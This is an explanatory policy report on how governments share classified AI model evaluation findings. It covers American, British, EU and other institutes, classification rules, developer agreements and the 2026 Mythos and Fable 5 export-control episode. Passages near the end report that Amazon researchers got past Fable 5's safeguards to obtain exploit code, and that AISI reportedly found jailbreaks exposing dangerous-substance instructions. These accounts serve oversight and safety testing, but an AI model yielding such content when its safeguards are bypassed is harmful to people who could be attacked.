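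Without that marking, sharing is fairly easy. An agency should make an agreement with the foreign recipient and encourage it to protect the material to the extent possible, but has some discretion over the terms. An agency can also relax its procedure. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Controlled Unclassified Information*, the service no longer requires a formal disclosure decision before sending such material to a foreign body, unless law or Defense Department policy demands one. CAISI belongs to a different department, so this change doesn't apply to it directly.

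### The British and European levels

British officials classify documents under a government-wide policy with three levels: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers nearly all government work, and authors can add the marking SENSITIVE where a leak would do more harm than usual. Whoever creates a document is responsible for choosing its level, so an AISI tester can mark a new result SECRET the same day, while a CAISI tester would have to send it to another agency to be classified. Whether a leak is a crime depends mainly on the Official Secrets Acts and later security legislation, not on the marking alone.

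The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose 2015 security rules set four classification levels. The levels are based on the harm that disclosure could do to the essential interests of the Union or one or more member states, so a result that endangered only one country could be classified. National authorities vet staff who need to read anything at the EU's Confidential level or above.

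| Expected harm from a leak | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | TOP SECRET | EU TOP SECRET |
| Serious | Secret | SECRET | EU SECRET |
| Some damage | Confidential | No separate level | EU CONFIDENTIAL |
| Disadvantage or embarrassment | Controlled, but not classified | OFFICIAL, marked SENSITIVE | EU RESTRICTED |

The levels in each row are only roughly equivalent, which causes practical problems. British officials who receive a document at a foreign Confidential level must give it either more protection than its author wanted or less, and will normally give it more. EU RESTRICTED is a classified level with no American counterpart, so the American order lets officials handle this material under lighter rules than their own Confidential material, provided that the protection is at least equivalent to what the EU requires.

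### The developer's consent

An institute's agreement with a developer may prevent it from sharing a finding even when secrecy law allows it to. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It planned to give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the British institute, so the parties evidently expected the two institutes to share some results. The parties announced no similar plan for Japan, the EU or the rest of the Network.

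The promise has some legal force. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. Not every finding contains a trade secret. The finding that a model gives good advice on growing viruses probably doesn't, but a description of the training that produced the skill might. A confidentiality agreement can cover both kinds of information.

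If an agency classifies a finding about a borrowed model, the developer's agreement may require the company to consent to the release of a document that its staff can't read without clearances. The NNSA avoided a similar difficulty by writing its list of nuclear indicators at a level that Anthropic's staff could read. The parties could more simply agree before the test which governments may receive which kinds of result.

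An institute could break its promise in an emergency, and few people would blame it if lives were at stake, but developers might then give it access to fewer models. The AI Office depends less on their goodwill because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information about the most capable general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. The act also requires it to respect confidentiality. The Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection, but neither CAISI nor AISI is clearly a regulator.

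None of this applies to an open-weight model that the testers downloaded from a public source. The institute then does not need a developer's permission, so only secrecy law can prevent it from sharing the finding with an ally.

### From the American file to a foreign reader

Once the developer has agreed, an American official must decide whether to disclose the classified finding. Under the order, an agency may give another agency's secret to a foreign government with the originating agency's consent, or in accordance with a statute, a directive or the president's direction. The National Disclosure Policy covers military information. DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, teaches it as a separate subject. Officials normally weigh what the United States gains, whether the recipient will protect the secret, and whether a smaller disclosure would be enough.

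The two governments also need a security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own and not to pass them on without permission. The United States has had a general one with Britain since 1961 and signed agreements with Japan and the EU in 2007. Such an agreement permits sharing but doesn't require it.

A release marking then lists the countries that may receive the document. "REL TO USA, GBR" means officials may release it to Britain. Another common marking covers the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It matches the Network's membership poorly, because it leaves out six of the ten members that AISI listed in July 2026 and includes New Zealand, which isn't a member.

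The recipient must have a clearance from their own government and a need for the information. When a document is shared with Japan, for example, only particular officials can read it, and the country's best-qualified tester may not be one of them.

The document must also be sent and stored on computer systems approved for secrets. In the United States, a committee under the director of the National Security Agency sets binding security rules for such systems (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). This requirement is harder to meet for AI testing than for ordinary intelligence reports, because a partner who wants to rerun a classified test must type secret questions into the model, so the model must also run on an approved system. In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance on how agencies should handle classified and controlled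 information when they use AI.

After delivery, originator control applies, so a foreign recipient may not pass a secret on without the consent of whoever produced it. Within the American government, one agency may pass a secret to another unless the originator has marked it otherwise. Originator control also covers secrets that foreign governments give the United States. Under the American order, officials must presume that leaking information a foreign government gave in confidence would cause damage. The same protection covers material that two governments produced jointly under a confidential arrangement. If AISI and CAISI wrote a secret assessment together, either could therefore prevent the other from showing it to Canada.

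The order's emergency exception lets an agency head disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible individuals, even if the originator has restricted it, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible and promptly tell the originator. The exception isn't limited to threats to American lives, so an agency head could arguably use it to warn a foreign official. It would be hard to use for a model that might help someone build a weapon next year, because that threat is serious but not imminent. The exception also doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data.

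### The British and American memorandum of 2024

The closest partnership between two institutes is based on a much simpler document, a memorandum of understanding between the US and British AI safety institutes. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed it on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. The institutes would develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

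The memorandum is a statement of intent and does not change secrecy law. A secret finding still needs a disclosure decision and is sent under the security agreement of 1961, and a borrowed model still needs its developer's consent. The memorandum adds a habit of working together and compatible methods, so a British tester who receives an American score is more likely to know how to interpret it.

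The cooperation described in the memorandum has continued. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology agreement that included a partnership between the institutes. The institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. It is less clear whether the memorandum is still the basis for this work or the 2025 agreement has in effect replaced it.

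### One finding and four recipients

The following example is constructed. The finding, the company and the decisions are invented, while the security agreements are real.

An American company lends CAISI an unreleased model. CAISI gives it 100 questions that the Defense Department wrote and classified as Secret, all on laboratory work with a dangerous virus. The model gets 83 right, and CAISI concludes that it could help a person with basic training to make a known weapon. The Defense Department's classification guide lists scores on this test as Secret, so CAISI marks both the score and the finding Secret. The company's agreement lets CAISI share results with AISI, but CAISI needs permission to share them with anyone else.

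**AISI.** The company's agreement already covers AISI, and the Defense Department agrees to release the score and the finding but not the questions. An official adds a release marking for Britain, and cleared staff at AISI read the document on an approved system a few days later. AISI would like to warn hospital laboratories and tell its German counterparts, but originator control requires it to first ask CAISI in Washington, which must ask both the Defense Department and the company. AISI also can't check whether the score of 83 is right without the questions.

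**The Japanese institute.** The company gives permission. The 2007 agreement with Japan covers classified military information, so lawyers have to decide whether it extends to a finding about a commercial chatbot. They conclude that it does, because the Defense Department wrote the test. Officials approve the release and add Japan to the marking. But suppose nobody at the Japanese institute has the right clearance or an approved system. The document then goes to a cleared official in a ministry instead. Japan has the warning, but the official can't discuss it with the people who know what an 83 means. A Japanese law that took effect in May 2025 extended clearances to sensitive economic information, which should make this problem easier to fix.

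The 2007 agreement with the EU covers the Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, so there is a legal route for sharing the finding with the office. The company refuses permission because the AI Office could use the finding against it as a regulator, and the case ends before any disclosure official has looked at it. The AI Office could try to use its own powers, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about, and those powers are aimed at models on the European market. If the company changed its mind, the Commission would still need American consent to inform the member states, which run the hospitals and police forces that might have to respond.

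**A Network member without a security agreement.** The company has no objection and the Defense Department would like to help, but the two governments have no security agreement, so the classified result can't be shared. They could negotiate an agreement, but the model would probably be released first. The emergency exception doesn't apply because nobody knows of an attack in preparation. The member can receive only an unclassified warning that leaves out the secret parts.

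If CAISI had written its own questions from published biology, the Defense Department's marking would not have applied, and the result would have been unclassified unless an official with original classification authority had decided to classify it. With the company's permission, CAISI could then have sent it to all four recipients as controlled information. But the questions might have been worse, since the Defense Department's writers could draw on knowledge that isn't in any journal. CAISI would have had to weigh that loss before the test began, when it did not yet know whether it would find anything to warn about.

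## What each national body is for since 2025

When the Network began in November 2024, most members wanted their institutes to do much the same job, testing models and advising the government. The institutes' missions have since diverged. In Britain, an alarming finding may lead ministers to write an open letter to businesses. In the United States, the same finding may stay in a classified file, and in Brussels it could become evidence against the company that made the model. An institute deciding whether to share a result has to consider what the recipient will do with it.

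### The American centre and its agreements

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from safety. NIST later dropped "safety" from its industry consortium's name too, although one of the consortium's six task groups still works on chemical and biological security.

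Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing. He told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyber attack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to examine foreign models for back doors and to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation of American technology.

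The instruction about foreign regulation makes it harder for CAISI to share results with the EU. A finding that an American model is dangerous is what a European regulator would need to act against the model's developer. CAISI's mandate doesn't forbid sharing such a finding with the European Commission, but an official who wanted to share it would have to explain how doing so served American interests, and would also face objections from the developer.

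In November 2024 the US institute began to lead a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which kept its role after the institute was renamed CAISI. In a May 2026 announcement, CAISI described the taskforce as a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on evaluations, and said that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. This gives a small technical centre access to people who know about weapons. It also means that more of the centre's results may have to be kept secret, because when an Energy Department expert contributes a classified question, that department's rules apply too.

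The same announcement introduced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By May 2026 it therefore had agreements with five leading developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model can do without first getting past its refusals.

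The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so within a year its work had moved somewhat closer to that of the intelligence agencies. According to the announcement, the agreements would give the American government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. The announcement did not mention sharing the results with any foreign government.

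CAISI can't make anybody act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to it. The Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. CAISI is part of the department that formally made that decision, so organizational distance alone can't explain its weak position.

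### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned the most sensitive part of cyber testing to other agencies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's third section creates a classified process for benchmarking models, or comparing them on a standard set of tests, and a voluntary scheme under which developers show their models to the government early.

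The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) have to build the tests. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems, and Homeland Security acts through its cyber-defence agency, CISA. The departments had until 1 August to develop the process and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

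The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the director does so with cyber and technology officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon. No allied government has a part in the decision.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If it is, the government may have access for up to 30 days before the company releases the model more broadly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether they could choose a foreign institute. The purpose eWeek describes doesn't rule this out,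 since foreign hospitals also use American software, but both the developer and Washington would have to choose the ally's institute.

The order expressly does not authorise a licence or permit for new models, so a company may refuse to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes significant institutional machinery behind the voluntary arrangement, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Developers also know that the same government can restrict their exports. Most large American developers will probably cooperate, as much out of prudence as goodwill.

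The order's main effect for an ally is that a cyber result may be classified from the start. If the classification guide for the NSA's classified tests already covers scores, a model's score on them needs no original classification decision. This removes the wait of up to 30 days that a new CAISI result could face, but it also removes the chance for somebody to leave the score unclassified. Sharing the score with an ally would then require a disclosure decision, and if that took four weeks, the ally would learn of the danger at about the time the model went on sale.

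The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A finding about biological or chemical weapons, however serious, doesn't make a model "covered". CAISI, TRAINS and the departments with expertise in those weapons still handle such findings.

CAISI's role in the new arrangement is harder to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists NIST, CAISI's parent, among the agencies that design a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, but not among those responsible for the classified benchmarks. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, so the order has not excluded it entirely.

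The order also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would object to such defences in isolation, but argues that the order as a whole deserves more scrutiny. The deadline for the benchmarks passed in August, and it is unclear to outsiders what the process has produced since. The NSA could have tested and designated several models without the public, or most allies, learning of it.

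### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented it. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal reporter's story in Hindustan Times. The sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that the White House had earlier made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies.

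When asked about the halt, the White House neither confirmed nor denied it, but praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together. Later reports support the story. Transformer also found that the administration had stopped the assessments in June. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

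The halt was probably still in force in early November, since the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It did not block every paper, because CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese and anyone could download it, so the paper needed no developer's consent and embarrassed no American company. Another possible reason is that AISI was the co-author. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed, and one paper is weak evidence that the policy had changed.

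Rivalry inside the administration, rather than a finding too dangerous to publish, may explain much of CAISI's silence. According to the story from June, some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the evaluation of models, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If so, an ally can infer very little about how dangerous a model is from the absence of a report on it.

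By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits a wider policy. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Control over the centre has also moved closer to the president. CNA, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been reporting to the White House informally.

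The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that Raman, the head of NIST, would run the centre until the department found a permanent director. The department had not found one by November. A British official who had built a working relationship with the director would have had to start again three times in a year.

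People disagree about whether the move to the White House will weaken the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, saw a broader attempt to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. Others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps add to its small budget of about $10 million a year. Both could happen, since a centre with the president's attention might influence American decisions more than CAISI did while telling foreign partners less.

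### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, four months before the American change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, directed it towards risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and serious crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

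Under its new name, AISI still works on both deliberate misuse and risks that come from the models themselves. Kyle wrote to Parliament in 2025 that the government had to consider the second kind of risk as well. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, by contrast, concentrated on misuse and on competition with foreign rivals.

AISI remains a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but has close ties to the secret parts of government. In March 2026, a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that AISI works with the national security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was its interim director for a time. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A finding can therefore reach both the intelligence agencies and Downing Street through few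 intermediaries.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among its tasks telling policymakers "across the UK and allied governments" about new capabilities and risks. This commits AISI to informing allies in general, without specifying which findings it will pass on. It still gives a British official a reason to share a result, while an American counterpart would have to find such a reason elsewhere.

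Like CAISI, AISI has no power to make a developer hand over a model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an MP asking whether the government's reliance on voluntary commitments was sufficient. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Neither would let AISI demand an unreleased model. Developers can therefore withhold models, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI.

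AISI has more money than CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also compared two developers' reports on new models and concluded that AISI was better at the work, because the reports credited several vulnerabilities to AISI and none to CAISI. That may be right, but the comparison covers only two reports, and CAISI could have reported weaknesses that the developers did not credit publicly.

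AISI differs most in what it publishes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Leung, at the launch of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, calling it the most robust public evidence so far from a government body on the progress of AI. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos, and the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders about the threat. In *AI cyber threats*, they warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. They also passed on AISI's finding, quoted in Wiggin's *Cyber Security*, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

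Because ministers published the letter, it reached allies as well as British companies, with no need for a release marking or security clearances. Two weeks later, Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A judgement such as "more capable than any earlier model" is enough to make a foreign government look at its own defences, but it doesn't include the detail needed to check whether AISI was right.

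### The letter of November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a more general warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was about the possibility that AI systems would soon build their successors with little human involvement. Burnham had AISI publish the letter the next day.

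The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as writing that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) adds that the letter drew on figures reported by OpenAI and Anthropic and on AISI's evaluation of an OpenAI model.

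The directors could be open because the letter concerned the loss of human control, and a reader can't build anything from the statement that safety techniques have limits. A letter about virology tests would have been harder to publish a day after it was written, even if it were just as cautious about uncertainty. The quick release of the directors' letter is therefore good evidence that the British government wants a public debate on AI, but weaker evidence that it would publish a finding about weapons.

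The decision to publish also came from the prime minister. CAISI published assessments too, until the White House told it to stop. A future British government could do the same to AISI, since no statute protects its independence. Parliament has limited ways to find out what AISI withholds. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that almost two months had passed before anyone confirmed its request for a meeting.

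Burnham used the letter to argue for international rules. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he offered AISI's expertise to other countries and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Under one of its four principles, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and governments and the public would be told of the risks. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

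The offer of expertise could help a country with a new institute learn to run its own tests. It doesn't include American secrets that AISI holds, because those remain under originator control whatever the prime minister has promised.

### The European Union's regulator

Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office can compel companies to cooperate. Its powers under the AI Act of 2024 apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and are strongest for those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will.

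The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies may show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer therefore performs most of the evaluations, and the AI Office checks them.

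If the AI Office is not satisfied, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's usual interface or other technical means, and can require the source code. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation.

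The AI Office's powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or AISI, but they apply later because the duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. A developer that gives AISI access to a model two months before release may not give the AI Office its safety report until the product is about to go on sale. If the company launches in America first, or never offers the model in Europe, the office may have no grounds to act. CAISI and AISI depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, but they can see a model while its developer can still change it easily.

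The AI Office also has a narrower role in security. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The office can examine whether a commercial chatbot would help someone make a weapon, because that is a risk of a product on the market, but it has no intelligence service to find out whether anyone is trying to make one.

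The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of business secrets, whereas the American NSA judges "covered" models through a classified process. But a model is on the European list mainly because a company used a great deal of computing power, so a foreign government would learn little from the list about what the model can do.

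### France, Asia, Canada and Australia

France created its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 by linking existing bodies, without founding a new legal entity. The economy ministry's directorate for business coordinates it with the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. The secretariat oversees the rules for protecting French defence secrets and contains the national cyber-defence agency, ANSSI. A worrying result can therefore reach people with security clearances, and people who can warn hospitals, without leaving the group that produced it.

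France doesn't have to share that result with the AI Office. The EU's founding treaties allow a member state to withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office could in principle be investigating a model while INESIA held a classified finding about it. The French government would have to weigh the benefit of European enforcement against the risk of exposing its methods. If it withheld the finding, the office might never learn that it existed.

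Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and serves several ministries. It is known mainly for guides that help companies evaluate their own systems. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies but contains no penalties. South Korea's institute is part of a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry holds that power, and the institute supplies technical advice.

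Singapore placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University, where it works with the government's digital development authority on test methods and the Network's joint exercises. Although a university is a good place to recruit researchers and publish their work, it is poorly suited to receiving secret documents from abroad.

Canada and Australia both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but their institutes are in civilian industry departments. Canada's opened in November 2024, and Australia, which had already joined the Network, announced its own a year later. A classified American warning would normally go to each country's signals intelligence agency, and officials there would decide whether the institute's testers needed to see it.

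The table compares the nine bodies as of late 2026. The entries on access to secrets are partly inferred from each institute's place in its government, since few governments describe that access publicly.

| Body | Parent body | Legal power over developers | Access to secrets | Main audience | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Direct, through classified tests and TRAINS | White House, federal agencies, developers | Assessments halted in June 2026; one joint paper in July |
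| AISI, United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Direct, through security and defence bodies | Ministers, developers, allied governments | Frequent, if ministers agree |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and access, restrict models and propose fines | Possible for cleared staff, but no intelligence service | Commission, member states, developers | Mainly rules and guidance |
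| INESIA, France | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, and the economy ministry | None of its own | Direct, through the secretariat | French government | Mainly methods |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None of its own | Probably limited | Ministries and companies | Guides to evaluation |
| South Korea's institute | State-funded electronics research institute | None; the science ministry has some | Probably limited | Science ministry and companies | Research and methods |
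| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | None | Probably limited | Government and companies | Research and joint tests |
| Canadian institute | Innovation department (ISED) | None | Through security agencies | Government and researchers | Research and guidance |
| Australia's institute | Industry department | None | Through security agencies | Ministers and regulators | Little so far |

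### One finding and the duties that follow

Suppose all nine bodies hold the same finding, that an unreleased American model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software and break in through them without human help. This invented example assumes that secrecy law and the developer's agreement allow all of them to read the finding.

**United States.** The NSA's director would decide whether the model was covered. If so, the government could ask the developer for up to 30 days of access to the model before release, and the two could choose the maker of the hospital software as a trusted partner. CAISI could help with the tests and tell the developer what it found. CAISI could not delay the release, and it would need permission to warn the public while the halt lasted.

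**United Kingdom.** AISI would probably tell the developer, the NCSC and its own ministers, much as it seems to have done with Mythos. The NCSC could advise hospitals on protecting themselves, and ministers could publish a warning. No law would require them to do so, and AISI would have no legal power to stop the developer from releasing the model the next morning.

The EU AI Office would first have to check whether the developer intended to offer the model in Europe. If so, the company would have the main legal duty to assess and reduce the risk. The office could question the company, test the model and have the Commission restrict it, but it would have to protect trade secrets and give the company a chance to respond. Those safeguards make a decision more likely to survive in court, but a hospital with vulnerable software needs advice within days, and that advice would have to come from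 a national cyber agency.

In France, ANSSI could give that advice at once, because it belongs to the same secretariat that helps run INESIA. If the model was large enough and the developer served Korean users, the South Korean ministry could ask whether the developer had met its duty to manage risks. Japan's government could investigate and issue guidance. In Singapore, Canada and Australia, the institute would mostly explain the finding to the agencies responsible for cyber defence. The Canadian and Australian agencies might already have heard about it from the NSA.

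The sequence changes if the model's skill is in laboratory work on a virus. The NSA's benchmarks no longer apply, so the American response would depend on CAISI and the departments in TRAINS, with no fixed threshold or 30-day window designed for it. AISI would turn to defence scientists and health officials instead of the NCSC. The European procedure would hardly change, because the AI Act treats both dangers as systemic risks. The office would still need national health and police authorities to protect anyone outside the company's control.

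The institute with the best testers is therefore often the wrong first recipient for an urgent warning. An American official who wanted to protect foreign hospitals from the cyber model would do better to contact the NCSC and ANSSI directly and let AISI and INESIA explain the finding. For the virus model, the official would need a contact in each health ministry, and few of those ministries have anyone who can interpret an AI evaluation.

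## Who was allowed to test the strongest models in 2026

An institute that can't test a model has no findings of its own about that model and depends on what others choose to share. Whoever withholds the model therefore also withholds what the institute's own tests would have found, and doesn't have to classify anything to do so.

If AISI never receives the model that scored 83 on the virology test, it can still read the developer's report, but the developer decided which tests to run and how much to publish. AISI can also ask CAISI, but an American result may need a disclosure decision and a release marking before CAISI can share it. Or AISI can wait until the model goes on sale. By then attackers can use the model too, and AISI may only be able to test it with the safeguards on.

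AISI also loses control over who else can be warned. The British government would need at most the developer's consent to tell Germany about a result from AISI's own test, but it would need Washington's permission to share a classified American finding.

News reports about "access" often confuse testing the models with using them to secure software. Under the Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gives selected companies and agencies its Mythos models so that they can find and repair flaws in their own software. A ministry can benefit from this without doing AISI's job of measuring what the models could do for an attacker. In 2026 governments argued over both kinds of access.

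### From April to the June export controls

Anthropic first released Mythos in April, to a limited group of partners, and AISI tested it that month. Anthropic offered the EU access only in early June, after weeks of talks, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. European bodies therefore seem to have gone without the model for well over a month. They could read the British ministers' open letter about Mythos but could not check AISI's finding.

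On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week later, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release. One peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister repeated that AISI had tested both models, but neither confirmed nor denied the peer's account.

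Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official also confirmed the order.

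The reasons for the order are less clear. Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, and Anthropic said it had at first received only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon finding justified repairing the safeguards but hardly a worldwide shutdown. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's assessment.

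Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, lobbied for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the controls for all countries at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The administration first made an exception for a set of US organisations, allowing them to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, in a letter lifting the controls that Reuters saw, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to measures including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

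Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working out with the US government when foreign Glasswing partners could receive Mythos 5, so the end of the export controls did not by itself restore equal access for foreign and American defenders. Anthropic also promised designated US government partners, but no other governments, expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Its staff would work alongside the US government's testers.

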